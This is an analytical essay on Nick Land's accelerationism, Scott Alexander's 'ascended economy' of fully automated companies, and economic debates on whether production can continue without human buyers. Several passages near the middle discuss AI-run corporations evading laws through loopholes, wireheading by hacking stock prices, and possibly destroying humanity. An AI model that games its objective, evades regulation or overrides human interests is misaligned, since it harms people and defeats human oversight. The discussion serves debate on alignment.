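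Even economists who admire markets disagree about this. Lê contrasts Friedrich Hayek, who saw the market as an order that forms without anybody planning it, with Ludwig von Mises, who accepted that markets are emergent but insisted that they always come down to individual people's decisions. Land leans towards Hayek. Mises's position explains the same prices and investments without assuming any mind beyond those of the people involved.

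Land's capital also differs from Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, which gathers resources to make something, because it gathers resources only to gather more. In Bostrom's terms it has only intermediate goals. Land thinks any advanced intelligence would end up this way, so he rejects Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, under which a great intelligence could have any final goal. To make his case he imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him far cleverer but might change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land says that refusing the pill means trusting something more than intelligence, and he thinks nobody can keep that up. A commenter on the LessWrong review objects that Gandhi has other options, such as looking for a safer way to become cleverer. And a person who prefers to keep the values he has may be cautious without contradicting himself.

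### Gadgets and limits

Williams and the political theorist Nick Srnicek admired Land's impatience but doubted that capitalism would produce the technological progress he expected. Their "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics" (2013) called for a left-wing accelerationism that would speed up technology while abolishing capitalism. In *Escape Velocities*, published the same year, Williams wrote that the best people could now hope for was "marginally improved consumer gadgetry", alongside political inertia and ecological collapse. He argued that capitalism directed research toward narrow and often fruitless ends, and that the great space programmes had shrunk since the 1970s. He accused Land of confusing speed with acceleration, since society may be moving fast, but only within capitalist rules that never change.

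Land answered in 2017 that the manifesto depended on an artificial distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration. Whatever consistently accelerates society, he wrote, will necessarily be capital. But this makes his claim true by definition. If a government laboratory produced the next major invention, Land could call the laboratory capital too, so we can't learn from his answer whether private firms bring transformation or just phone upgrades.

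Land could give a better answer by pointing to large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. He mentions them in the interview with Lê, where he also concedes that his circle's despair about politics strangling capitalism was overstated. Competing companies built most of these models, which are hard to describe as marginally better gadgets. They support Land's view that capitalism could still produce a large technological change, but they don't settle whether Williams was right that capital alone wouldn't produce a better society.

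He reports a further objection, from the philosopher Reza Negarestani. Computers work in separate steps and round off their measurements, while natural processes are continuous, and in complex systems tiny rounding errors grow into very different results. Negarestani concludes that a future built on computation can't have the scope that Land gives it. This objection seems weak, because a trading firm can outgrow its rivals with an imperfect model of the weather, as long as its model is better than theirs.

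Tuomas's objection about climate is more serious. He thinks an ecological disaster caused by capitalism is more likely than a takeoff of machine intelligence, and he found nothing substantial on the subject in Land's work. He cites Bitcoin against Land, because the computers that produce it use huge amounts of energy. In Land's terms, the "temporary host" could die before capital was able to live without it. The feedback loop would still explain how things came to this point, but the host would have either outlived capital or died with it.

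He also asks how Land can know where capital is going. If capital has its own alien purposes, a human philosopher like Land has no special reason to expect it to move towards the future he finds exciting. It might go nowhere, or slow itself down.

### What Land wants from it

Most people who describe an economy with no place for humans mean to warn against it, as Scott Alexander did when he borrowed from Land. Land, by contrast, complains that capital hasn't yet separated itself enough from people, as Tuomas puts it. A critic in Triple Ampersand (2019) argues that Land sees even human annihilation as auspicious, because he takes from the French writer Georges Bataille the idea that people long for extreme experiences that destroy them.

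Elsewhere he seems merely uninterested in the question. When Lê says that audiences keep asking how he feels about all this, and that he dismisses the question as beside the point, Land agrees completely. Since the early 2010s Land has supported neoreaction, a far-right movement hostile to democracy. He is drawn to the idea of states run as companies because he thinks it would leave capital freer to grow.

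Land judges allies by the same standard. He tells Lê about a communist writer known as Jehu, who wants to accelerate capitalism until it makes human labour obsolete and everybody has free time. Jehu expects people to remain at the end of the process, with machines working for them. Land has a different end in mind, but says this doesn't matter to him because Jehu also wants to speed up the process.

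## Scott Alexander's ascended economy, a company stripped of its people

Land writes about capital as a whole, and it can be hard to tell from his work what would happen inside a particular firm. Scott Alexander applied the idea to a single company that makes batteries for electric cars. He told its story twice within a few days, first in the Slate Star Codex review of 28 May 2016 and then in "Ascended Economy?", and changed some important details in the second version.

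### The battery company, person by person

At the start, everyone involved has their own reason for taking part. The scientist who invented the battery believes technology can improve people's lives. The workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a big yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A suburban mother buys a car to take her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but none of these people wants profit for its own sake.

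First the company fires its inventor and replaces her with a genetic algorithm, a program that generates many designs, keeps the ones that score best, varies and combines them, and repeats the process. The program can try far more designs than a scientist can, and it saves the company a salary. But the inventor also hoped to do some good, and might have spent a year on a battery that was easier to recycle even though no customer had asked for one. The program only improves designs on whatever the company has chosen to score.

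Then robots replace the workers. Once a robot can make a battery for less than a worker's wages, a company that keeps its workers risks being undersold by one that doesn't. Alexander says little about this step because many industries have already taken it. The company no longer supports any families, and the families have less to spend on cars.

A "superintelligent business-running algorithm" replaces the chief executive. The company saves a large salary and probably gains much more from better decisions. Losing the executive's spending on luxuries such as yachts matters little, but the company also loses some restraints on its behavior, because a person who wants a yacht usually also wants to stay out of prison and be welcome at the yacht club.

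Alexander calls all these decisions good from the point of view of profit, and it's easy to agree. The company's only remaining connections to people are the mother and perhaps some shareholders with yachts of their own. To remove these customers and shareholders, he changes his wording and asks the reader to imagine that they have gone, rather than having the company fire them.

Alexander does suggest how the shareholders might be removed. Hedge fund managers get rich by taking a cut of their clients' money, so an automated fund that took no cut would have an advantage even if it invested no better. He imagines a programmer combining a successful machine investor with a fund like The DAO. People would send it money and, a couple of years later, hopefully get back more. But this would remove the fund manager, not the people who sent the money. Alexander sees this difficulty, and later in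 the essay suggests that humans should always be the stockholders of last resort.

Alexander gives no such reason for the mother's disappearance. A company saves money by dismissing a worker but loses revenue when it loses a customer. If truck operators paid better, the battery maker might switch to supplying the trucks that carry raw materials. That would explain why this company no longer sells to mothers, but not why mothers have stopped buying cars from anybody. A reader called Graeme made a similar point in the first comment under the Slate Star Codex essay. He could imagine "managerbots" and "investorbots" but thought nothing could replace seven billion consumers. Even if AI made almost all of them obsolete within a few years, he wrote, a few million people who owned the first AIs would remain and be exceptionally rich.

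If both disappearances happen, the company makes batteries for trucks that carry materials to factories like its own. Alexander then imagines the same change everywhere, with automated banks lending to automated companies that supply other automated companies. This economy might invent space travel to reach new raw materials, and raise armies to steal the technological secrets of alien worlds. He compares it to strategy games in which players mine resources to build weapons to conquer territory with more resources.

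### From no humans to an accident

In the review, Alexander describes the outcome: "There are no humans left; it isn't economically efficient to continue having humans." He calls this the natural end of the economic system, because each step that eliminates people adds some efficiency.

This stretches the word "efficient" too far. Replacing the workers is efficient because the company gets the same batteries for less money. Eliminating the mother doesn't get anybody the same thing for less, since the car was for her. Efficiency could still threaten people if machines outbid them for land and energy. But in a market people can refuse to sell what they own, so somebody would have to take it or the law would have to stop protecting it. Hanson expects the law to keep protecting it, because rich ems would be reluctant to support confiscating human property in case their own was next.

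Alexander largely accepts this by the end of the same review. In the closing part of the Slate Star Codex text, preserved in a copy that a reader mailed to a discussion list, he writes that Hanson's arguments for the survival of ordinary humans, at least for a while, seem right. He imagines them in "weird Amish-style enclaves", living comfortably on their investments while the ascended economy buzzes around them and leaves them alone. The review therefore describes two possible outcomes, one without humans and one in which humans are still shareholders.

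"Ascended Economy?" is closer to the second. Alexander reprints the battery story "slightly edited for clarity", but he also removes the sentence about there being no humans left, and he replaces the banks that lent the company money to increase their own value with a venture capital fund controlled by an algorithm. He says many people rightly questioned the original idea and that he probably went too far. He now thinks companies exist to satisfy human demand at some level, so they could lose their connection to people only by accident. He considers two such accidents, a loop in which a steel company and a mining-robot company supply each other and a gradual drift of purpose.

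### Drift through a hundred layers

Alexander imagines a hundred layers of companies between human customers and a company that produces raw materials. He writes that if each layer is "slightly skew" to what the layer below it wants, the hundredth could be very skew.

A mother wants to get her child to soccer practice safely. The car maker wants her to choose its car, so it cares a lot about how safe the car seems in the showroom. The battery maker wants to pass the car maker's tests, its chemicals supplier wants to meet the price in the contract, and the mine wants to ship as many tonnes as it can. Each company does nearly what its customer asks, but the small differences add up, and the mine's goal is far from the mother's.

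Alexander gives no numbers, but as an illustration, suppose each layer keeps 99% of the purpose of the layer below. About 90% of the mother's purpose is left after ten layers, and about 37% after a hundred. If each layer keeps 95%, about 60% is left after ten layers and about 0.6% after a hundred. To keep half of the original purpose through a hundred layers, each company would have to keep about 99.3% of it.

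The original purpose can erode even if the errors don't all point the same way. If we treat "skew" as an angle, a company that keeps 99% of its customer's purpose has turned about 8 degrees away from it. After a hundred such turns in random directions, an average of 37% of the original purpose remains.

The calculation depends on errors compounding with nobody correcting them, and markets routinely correct some errors. If the chemicals are bad, the battery fails its tests and the supplier loses the contract. If the car is bad, the mother buys a different one, and the lost sale reduces orders all the way back to the mine. If a check of this kind restored the full purpose every ten layers, the loss would never exceed about 10% in the first example or 40% in the second, however many layers there were. A hundred layers is also a lot. The earlier car example had four layers of firms, which would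 keep about 96% of the purpose in the first case and 81% in the second.

But customers can only correct what they notice and pay for. A mother whose car keeps breaking down will avoid that brand, but she'll probably never hear about the river that the mine has polluted. Drift can therefore build up in the side effects of production while the products remain good. Alexander's argument is a better explanation of why companies do things people don't want than of how they could stop needing people, because the mine's revenue still depends on somebody buying a car, even if only 0.6% of the original purpose is left in the mine.

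Alexander's real example is a plan to spend millions of dollars building floating platforms exactly halfway between New York and London, so that traders could exploit the time light takes to cross the Atlantic. Suppose the same shares trade in both cities at slightly different prices. Light takes about 19 milliseconds to travel between the cities. A London trader who sees a low price in New York has to wait for the price to arrive and then for the order to travel back, so the order reaches New York about 37 milliseconds after the price was set. An order sent from the midpoint can reach either city about 19 milliseconds after a price is set there, soon enough to buy the shares before the London trader does.

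Alexander isn't sure which human's needs this serves, or whether there is a limit to how much of an economy could consist of it. The platforms are a good example of waste, since the trader who gets there first mostly takes money that another trader would have made. They are not a very good example of drift through many layers, because the people who would profit from them are only a step or two away, and their motives are as human as the chief executive's wish for a yacht.

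### Economium and glacier water

Alexander also worries about an economy that still serves its customers but grows absurdly large. He imagines a shockwave of "economium", a word he made up for matter arranged to maximize shareholder return, spreading across the galaxy at the speed of light. The word is modelled on computronium, matter arranged to compute as much as possible, and hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

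But there would still be only a few billion people for all this matter to serve. In the review, Alexander says that today's economy doubles about every fifteen years. Three hundred years at that rate, or twenty doublings, would make it about a million times larger. If the population stayed the same, the average person would have to consume as much as a million average people do now. Alexander compares this to selling glacier water to very rich people who have run out of better ways to spend their money, except that the glaciers would be on Pluto.

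This is quite different from the battery company's ending. People still own the economy and are still its customers, but they run out of things to want. Alexander says Pluto water sounds pretty good. He writes that if governments and charities gave every citizen a few shares, this would be a really good outcome, at least for a time.

### Regulation as an alignment problem

He doesn't expect it to last, because the political problem of regulating companies would eventually become the scientific problem of Friendly AI, an older name for much of what researchers now call alignment.

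Alexander's argument begins with present-day companies, whose goal is simply to make money. The public wants them to do that without behaving unethically or harming bystanders, which is a more complicated goal and harder to measure. So governments forbid particular things, and companies look for loopholes, which they usually find, or take over the regulators. He thinks regulation still helps a bit.

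He thinks it would help much less with ascended corporations, his name for robot companies with robot workers and robot owners. Their only ethical qualms would be those somebody had programmed into them. He also expects them to be hard to reach, because they would run on cryptocurrencies and on computers in many countries at once. He imagines a government banning Uber, the ride-hailing company, and somebody writing a similar app that takes payment in bitcoin. The app uses a little of each fare to pay anybody who lends it computing power, and perhaps sends some profit to its author. The government could arrest the author, but Alexander thinks it couldn't destroy the business without arresting every driver and passenger.

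Governments could succeed with much less than that. The drivers work in public, in cars with number plates, and heavy fines for a few would deter many of the rest. A battery company is even easier to find, because its mines and factories must be in some country, whose police can close them. Alexander's argument works best for businesses that are almost entirely software. The mines, railways and robot factories that make his economy so imposing are the easiest part of it to regulate.

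His second argument would also apply to mines. He says an ascended corporation would pave over the Amazon rainforest for profit, since companies run by humans already do. If its programmers told it to obey local laws and Brazil banned the paving, the law would conflict with the company's goal, and Bostrom doubts that anybody can control a superintelligence with rules that conflict with its goals. Alexander compares trying to do so to challenging the machine to a battle of wits over whether the rule has a loophole, and writes that a clever enough machine will always find one. The only safe company would be one that didn't have the goal of paving over the rainforest, and giving a machine the right goals is the alignment problem.

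People can often fix a bad law once they see its flaws, but if Alexander is right, they might not get the chance to fix a badly designed ascended corporation. He suggests that a company whose goal is to maximize shareholder value might destroy all of South America, because the goal doesn't require shareholders to be alive to enjoy that value. It might even destroy humanity if other parts of the ascended economy could take over as investors. The essay thus returns to human extinction, but the cause is now a machine following its instructions literally rather than the inefficiency of people.

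Alexander seems to assume that companies become superintelligent while their regulators do not. Governments with equally clever machines could look for the loopholes first, but they would need to trust those machines, which is the alignment problem again. Alexander sees some reasons for hope. Many companies would approach superintelligence at about the same time and in public, so researchers might have more warning than they would of a sudden breakthrough in one laboratory. The companies might also agree among themselves on laws to protect economic growth, and perhaps those laws would forbid killing everyone.

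The companies might also stop growing altogether. If a company's goal is a high share price, it could hack into the stock market and change the number. Alexander calls this wireheading, after the idea of stimulating a brain's reward centre directly instead of doing something rewarding. He half-jokingly asks for credit as the first person to predict that the companies might take over the market, set every share price to infinity and never do anything again. Land could reply that companies which kept on building would soon replace the ones that had stopped.

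He ends by calling all this "nowhere near weird enough to be the real future", since he expects superintelligence to arrive first. The ascended economy depends on Hanson's assumptions that AI is hard, that no sudden explosion of intelligence is coming soon, and that the economy grows very fast. Alexander thinks we would end up with something like it if these hold but human-like ems don't do most of the work. He had attacked the first two assumptions in the review, complaining that Hanson preferred informal chats with AI experts to published surveys of hundreds of them.

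### Whether an economy like this is worth anything

Alexander calls the economy at the end of the battery story "utterly pointless" and sees it as a dystopia. He says Land doesn't, because Land confuses a maximally efficient economy with God. Alexander had been arguing with Hanson about similar futures for years.

In July 2014 Alexander was reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes a society more advanced than ours in which nobody is conscious and nobody's welfare matters morally. Bostrom called it "A Disneyland with no children." Alexander quoted the passage in *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* (2014) and explained how competition might lead to such a society. He imagined trillions of digital minds living at the edge of subsistence and able to edit themselves and one another. A mind that gave up earnings on principle would be replaced by one without that principle.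 Love, family, art and hobbies would disappear because they earn less than work. Bostrom feared that consciousness might disappear for the same reason.

Alexander had one faint hope, which he described as "total crackpottery". If the economy came to be made up of tiny agents acting on reflex, its behaviour might be regular enough to resemble a new kind of physics. Patterns could form in it and copy themselves. Over a long time they could evolve into thinking creatures, much as living things evolved from chemistry, without the agents underneath ever noticing.

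Bostrom's future seems empty because it has no conscious minds, and the battery company's economy seems empty because it has no human wants to serve. An economy of contented, conscious robots would have no humans, but the robots could still benefit from it. At the end of the review, Alexander suggests that if we suppress some of our horror, we could write off the ascended economy as morally neutral, since its machines would either have no conscious thoughts or be permanently blissful. It would then be bad mainly because of what it replaced, such as the people it pushed aside or the better futures that could have used the same resources.

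Ems are the harder case, because they begin as copies of people. Hanson advises readers who dislike the future he describes to look at it first from the ems' point of view, and to ask what they enjoy and take pride in. Employers would copy only people who love working eighteen hours a day, and Alexander concedes that such ems are hard to object to if we judge only by happiness. He still objects, pointing out that *Brave New World* also has plenty of food and full employment. He knows that his own values are provincial and arbitrary, but he would make any sacrifice to defend them.

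Hanson replied on his blog in *Alexander on Age of Em*. He was pleased with the review and noted that Alexander accepted nearly everything the book says about what would happen if ems arrived. They disagreed about how likely that was and how good the result would be. Hanson thought Alexander respected leisure too much and work too little to see minds that concentrate on their jobs as human, conscious or valuable. He found this ironic, since Alexander was working full time as a psychiatrist and also writing long essays. Hanson wrote that many copies of Alexander would be in demand in an em economy, pretty much just as he is.

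Hanson also doubted that competition would strip minds of their human habits as far as Alexander feared. Workers who take breaks get more done, and the gain doesn't seem to depend much on their motivation. A wandering mind notices problems and opportunities that a focused one misses. Love and sex help people form relationships, and people with good working relationships often do better than colleagues who only do their tasks. These habits evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so Hanson expected employers to adapt them to new uses instead of eliminating them.

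Readers who first meet the ascended economy in this reply might think the phrase is Land's. Hanson quotes Alexander's paragraph about the natural end of the economic system and inserts "[Nick Land's Ascended Economy]" at the start to show what the paragraph refers to. The insertion is faithful, since Alexander uses those words himself a little further on in the review. Alexander softened this to "inspired by" Land only in the later essay.

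Hanson's reply is convincing about people who love their work, but it leaves out Alexander's worst case, in which employers control their workers' reward centres. And if love survives because it helps colleagues get along, it will last only until an employer finds something cheaper that does the same job.

A commenter under Hanson's post described how this might happen. Suppose researchers modify an em to do the same work with 10% less computing power. Companies copy it until it has taken over a whole industry, and the researchers collect 5% of the ems' wages as a licence fee until somebody produces a better em. Plenty of other people will therefore try, and they could cut any part of the mind that doesn't earn enough to cover the computing power it uses. Hanson might answer that there is less to cut than it seems, and for a while he could well be right. But he claims only that thoughtless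 workers wouldn't be the most productive in the early em era, and says he isn't offering long-term assurances.

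## Whether production can continue without human buyers

In his battery story, Alexander asked the reader to imagine that the last human customer was gone, but he did not explain how the remaining companies would stay in business. Later in the Slate Star Codex essay, he tried to answer this with an example of two companies that need only each other. One buys mining robots and sells steel, and the other buys steel and sells mining robots. Each accepts either money or the other's product as payment, so in principle they could keep trading until they had filled the universe with steel and robots, whether or not anybody wanted them.

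### Steel into robots, robots into steel

Alexander gave no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a robot produces 12 tonnes of steel before it wears out, and building a robot takes 4 tonnes. A hundred robots then produce 1,200 tonnes, enough for 300 new robots, which produce enough for 900. The number triples each round because a robot produces three times the steel that went into it. If it produced only 4 tonnes, a hundred robots would be replaced by another hundred, and the companies could trade indefinitely without growing. At 3 tonnes, a hundred robots would be replaced by 75, then 56, and eventually none.

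A robot takes more than steel, of course. We can count each of the other costs as a share of one robot's working life. Mining and smelting 4 tonnes takes a third of a life. Suppose that assembling the new robot takes another sixth. Each new robot then uses up half an old one, so a hundred robots leave 200 successors. Furnaces also need energy, and if building and repairing the power supply takes a further third of a life, the total rises to five sixths and a hundred robots leave only 120. In general, the loop grows by a factor of

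1 ÷ (mining + assembly + energy + everything else),

with each cost measured in robot lives. It grows only if making a robot, including everything that goes into making it, uses up less than one robot.

Chips, lubricants, spare parts and roads all add to the inputs required, so a loop that seemed to triple could end up barely replacing itself. If even one necessary part comes from a factory that needs human technicians, the loop isn't closed, because the technicians will want to buy things other than steel with their wages. Alexander admitted that the real economy is far more complicated than his example and that he couldn't tell whether a whole economy could sustain itself this way, but he said one such loop would be enough.

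Ore also limits growth. Mining companies usually dig the easiest deposits first, and if poorer ore cut a robot's output from 12 tonnes to 8, mining would take half of its life instead of a third. The total in the example would then be exactly one, and growth would stop. Even with ore of constant quality, tripling can't last long. If production started with a hundred robots, a deposit holding a billion tonnes of steel would run out in the fourteenth round, and one ten times as large in the sixteenth.

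The companies could melt down old robots, so running out of ore would end growth without necessarily ending production. But they couldn't reuse energy. A loop running on scrap and sunlight would still need land for its solar panels, and people need land to grow food.

Some economic models leave out limits on natural resources. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes an economy in which AI and robots can do any work a person can. Its formula for output is Y = A F(K, L + M), where A stands for technology, K for ordinary capital, L for labour and M for machines. Because the formula adds M to L, machines can replace workers completely, and because companies can always build more machines and capital, no input in fixed supply holds back growth. The formula has no term for land or ore, which may be a fair simplification while both are plentiful, but it can't be used to predict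 how long that will last.

### How a loop could get started

Alexander didn't expect anybody to build such a loop on purpose, since it serves no human want. A very rich person could pay for one, but Alexander couldn't see why anyone would. The remaining possibility was an accident, and he linked to a case where two pricing programs had driven the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million.

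In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a blog post that the AI Incident Database has preserved, the biologist Michael Eisen described how two Amazon sellers drove up each other's prices. A researcher in his laboratory wanted another copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, which was out of print. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the prices of the new copies rise every day. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook, presumably to be slightly cheaper. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have the book and needed the margin to buy profnath's copy if somebody ordered one.

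Multiplying the two numbers gives about 1.268, so each day's changes raised the prices by roughly 27%. At that rate, a price of $135 takes about 51 days to reach $23.7 million. If profnath had undercut its rival by 22% instead of less than 1%, the product would have been below one and the prices would have fallen. The condition has the same form as the one for the robots because, in both cases, each round starts from the result of the last.

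The case shows that two programs, each following a sensible enough rule, can produce a result neither seller wanted. But the loop involved only prices. Nobody printed or bought a book at $23 million, and leaving the programs running cost the sellers almost nothing, whereas a steel company would need ore, energy and robots for every round. The pricing loop ended as soon as somebody noticed it, when profnath cut its price to $106.23 and bordeebook followed at $134.97. A loop of real factories would be harder to notice because its sales and output would look healthy.

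An economy without human buyers might also start deliberately. Alexander thought people might create small non-human buyers, like his automated charity for mathematics, and that these might account for 0.1% of the preferences guiding the economy. He reasoned that they would matter only in proportion to the money they held. But their share could grow. Suppose an automated fund starts with 0.1% of all wealth and reinvests everything, growing by 5% a year, while everyone else spends enough that their wealth grows by only 2%. After about 240 years the fund would hold half of all wealth. For most of that time, though, its returns would have to come from companies that sell to people.

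An ordinary economy could also turn into a loop by losing its household customers. Suppose a steelworks sells 800 tonnes to robot makers and 400 to companies that make family cars. Robots replace workers, families buy fewer cars, and the steelworks cuts the price of its spare steel. This makes robots cheaper, and if somebody expects more robots to be profitable, the spare steel goes into making them. Nobody has to want a pointless economy for this to happen. But somebody has to expect a profit, and a mining company whose orders have just fallen by a third is unlikely to buy more mining robots. Economists argued about a very similar problem a century before Alexander.

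### Coal and iron to make more coal and iron

In *Place of Labor and Labor Theory in Tugan Baranovsky's Theoretical System*, Nenovsky counts Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky (1865–1919) among the economists from the Russian Empire who influenced economic thought around the world. Tugan-Baranovsky set out his theory of markets in a 1901 book on commercial crises in England and returned to it in a 1905 book on Marxism. Many socialists expected capitalism to run short of customers because it kept workers poor. He replied that production creates its own market, as long as industries grow in the right proportions to one another.

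Tugan-Baranovsky's argument starts with a factory that replaces a worker with a machine. The worker buys less bread, but the machine needs fuel, oil and eventually a replacement, so coal mines and engine works sell more. Total sales need not fall, although the goods change. He took this to its limit in a passage that the Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin quotes in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* (1925). A single remaining worker could tend all the machines in the country. If the capitalists also cut their own consumption in order to expand, industry would use coal and iron to produce more coal and iron until the minerals ran out. He admitted that this might sound like utter nonsense, but insisted that it was true.

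Alexander's steel and robots are much the same idea, and they run into the same limit. Bukharin thought the idea ridiculous, and wrote that if industry made coal and iron only for the sake of more coal and iron, its last worker might as well spend the day spitting at the ceiling. He pointed out that new machinery is usually used to make something, so more machines in the textile industry mean more linen, and an economy with almost no workers would produce a "Mont Blanc" of consumer goods that its few capitalists couldn't use up.

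The point about linen is a good one, because a closed loop has no use for textile mills, breweries or family cars. Much of today's industry would have to close or convert before such a loop could be the whole economy. The joke about the ceiling is weaker, because it shows only that the activity would be pointless, and pointless activity can still make a profit.

Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish-born Marxist active in Germany, had already replied to Tugan-Baranovsky in 1913. She complained in *The Accumulation of Capital* that his whole proof was a table of figures adapted from Marx, in which the industries that make machinery and those that make consumer goods grow in step. The sums can be continued indefinitely on paper, and he took this as proof that real economies behave the same way.

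Luxemburg also asked who the growth in Marx's table was for. In her reading, the coal industry expands so that the iron industry can expand, iron supports the growth of the machine industry, and machines support the growth of the consumer industries, which feed the growing number of workers in coal, iron and machines. She wrote that capitalists who build machines in order to build more machines are producing "to no purpose whatever". She concluded that capitalism had to sell its surplus to buyers outside the system, such as peasants and people in countries that weren't yet capitalist.

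Tugan-Baranovsky's evidence was that mining and machinery were growing faster than consumer industries in the industrial countries, which he took as a sign that human consumption mattered less and less. Luxemburg accepted the trend but explained it differently. She argued that as labour becomes more productive, a larger share of work goes into tools and materials, and she expected this to happen even faster under socialism, where production would exist to meet human needs. She also quoted Karl Kautsky, another Marxist, who wrote that a peasant household once grew its own flax and made its own linen, whereas by his time hundreds of enterprises might share in making one shirt, some by producing rails and steam engines. Trade between firms can therefore grow enormously even when the final product is still made for a person.

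### Prices that would keep both companies growing

Luxemburg's question about purpose leaves open whether Tugan-Baranovsky's economy could work. The mathematician John von Neumann came much closer to an answer in a paper he first read at Princeton in 1932, which appeared in German later in the decade and in English as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945).

Von Neumann imagined an economy as a list of goods and a list of processes that turn some goods into others. Machines appear among both the inputs and the outputs, and a partly worn machine counts as a different good from a new one. He assumed that companies could use processes on any scale and that supplies of labour and natural resources were unlimited. Workers consume the necessities of life, which count as an input to production, as fuel does, and the economy reinvests everything else.

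He then asked which processes would run, how fast the economy could grow without changing its proportions, and what prices and interest rate would go with that growth. Let a be the quantity of a good that a process uses up, b the quantity it produces, and x the scale on which the process runs. The economy can grow by a factor α each period if, for every good,

α × (sum of a × x) ≤ (sum of b × x).

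In von Neumann's model, no period can use more of any good than the previous period produced. At the model's prices, no process earns more than the going rate of interest. Companies don't run a process that would lose money, and the price of any good they overproduce falls to zero. Von Neumann proved that a solution always exists, that the growth factor and the interest factor are equal, and that technology alone determines both.

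Suppose that, for the two companies, mining takes one period and building robots takes another, and that the robot maker starts with some robots in stock. If a robot costs 8 tonnes of steel, the mining company can buy 150 with its 1,200 tonnes. The robot maker can turn that steel into 300 new robots. But the 150 robots at the mine produce only 1,800 tonnes, enough to buy 225, so 75 robots go unsold and the price has to come down. At 5 tonnes, the mining company would want more robots than the robot maker could build.

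At a price of about 6.9 tonnes per robot, the two companies grow at the same rate. The 1,200 tonnes buy 173 robots, which produce about 2,080 tonnes, enough to buy all 300 new robots. Each company grows by roughly 73% a period, tripling every two periods, and neither is ever short of a customer.

Von Neumann's growth model is the best evidence that production can continue without human buyers. As Peskin points out in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* (2019), the model doesn't distinguish producers from consumers. It treats a worker as a process that uses up food and supplies labour, so replacing every worker with a robot wouldn't change the mathematics.

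Von Neumann's model is much weaker evidence that a production loop without human buyers would come about than that one could exist. He allowed the growth factor to be less than one, because the available techniques might be unproductive, like the robot that yields 3 tonnes of steel but takes 4 to build. He also assumed that owners put all their surplus back into production, which Luxemburg had questioned. The model leaves out any doubt owners might have about finding customers the following year.

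### Why companies keep investing

Michal Kalecki, a Polish economist, assessed the old dispute in a 1967 essay included in *Collected Works of Michal Kalecki* (1991). He thought Tugan-Baranovsky was right about the character of capitalism. Companies exist to make profits, so using coal and steel to produce more coal and steel makes as much sense to them as baking bread, if it pays. But Kalecki thought Tugan-Baranovsky had confused what may happen with what actually happens. Any level of output can find buyers if investment is high enough, but Tugan-Baranovsky never explained why capitalists would keep investing that much.

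Kalecki's own example is an economy whose stock of buildings and machines grows by 4% a year. Each year 3% of the stock also wears out, so companies have to invest 7% of its value. If the stock is worth $1,000 billion, they spend $70 billion, sell everything they produce, and have no reason to stop.

Now suppose owners become slightly more cautious and cut their investment from $70 billion to $60 billion. Orders for machinery fall by a seventh. Machine makers lay off workers, who buy less, so companies that make consumer goods lay off workers too, until total income has fallen by about 14% relative to capital. With factories idle, owners are no longer willing to invest even $60 billion. Kalecki saw no reason to think growth would return by itself. The economy could settle into merely replacing what wears out. He expected it to grow only if something kept pushing investment up, such as inventions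 that give companies investing today an advantage over those that invested yesterday.

An economy without workers would avoid most layoffs, but demand could still fall between companies run by machines. If the mining company orders fewer robots because it expects a bad year, the robot maker buys less steel, which helps cause the bad year. Von Neumann's prices would keep production growing only as long as both companies expected it to grow.

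Whether production continues therefore depends largely on the software running the companies. A program that maximizes profit would cut its orders when it forecast lower sales, just as a human manager does. A program instructed to reinvest everything would keep ordering whatever the forecast. Kalecki remarked that capitalists make their investment decisions separately, and that if they invested together as a class, they could follow Tugan-Baranovsky's recipe. Thousands of automated companies running copies of one program might come closer to investing as a class than human owners ever have. They could also all make the same mistake of spending their savings on machines that produce less than they cost to replace.

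Governments can also be buyers. Luxemburg noted that states buy weapons, which no household consumes, and Kalecki thought that by the 1960s such purchases played a leading role in keeping American industry busy. He added that the money has to come from borrowing or taxes on profits, because workers who are taxed to pay for weapons buy correspondingly less of everything else. Alexander's machine economy also has armies, and Kalecki's argument suggests that they could be among its more reliable customers. But Kalecki was describing a state that collects taxes and orders weapons, whereas Alexander imagined an economy that nobody controls any longer.

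### Bubbles

*The Autofac Era*, the LessWrong essay that borrows its title from Dick's story, predicts that if nobody builds artificial general intelligence in the next five years, machines will probably do much of the work while human consumers continue to drive all economic activity. In discussion, a reader asked why this was more plausible than Alexander's version. The reply was that nobody has a good reason to automate consumption, because consumption is why people do everything else. A part of the economy that begins to serve only itself is called a bubble, and it collapses. If the whole economy became a single bubble, it might sustain itself, but the smaller bubbles would probably burst before they could merge.

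Ordinary bubbles burst when the expected customers don't appear. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed, and many went bankrupt when the traffic failed to appear. Most of the cable was still there afterwards, but it couldn't be used to make more cable, so only customers could make it valuable.

A loop that meets the growth condition doesn't have this weakness, because each round's output is exactly what the next round needs. But if people own the mining company, and it grows by 73% a period without ever paying a dividend, they may be happy to wait only for a while. Eventually they'll want bread and houses, which the loop doesn't make. They can sell their shares, but the buyers will have the same problem. In the end the shares are worth what the steel and robots could earn by making things for people. If shareholders stop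 believing the company will ever do this, they will sell their shares, and may well insist that it sell the robots for scrap.

The bubble objection is a strong argument that production loops without human buyers won't develop in an economy with human owners, but it is much weaker if the owner is a program with no use for consumer goods.

### Growth without wages

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo studies growth on the assumption that AGI can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power ("compute"). He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. In his model, as compute expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. Wages approach the cost of the compute that could do the same job, and labour's share of national income falls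 towards zero.

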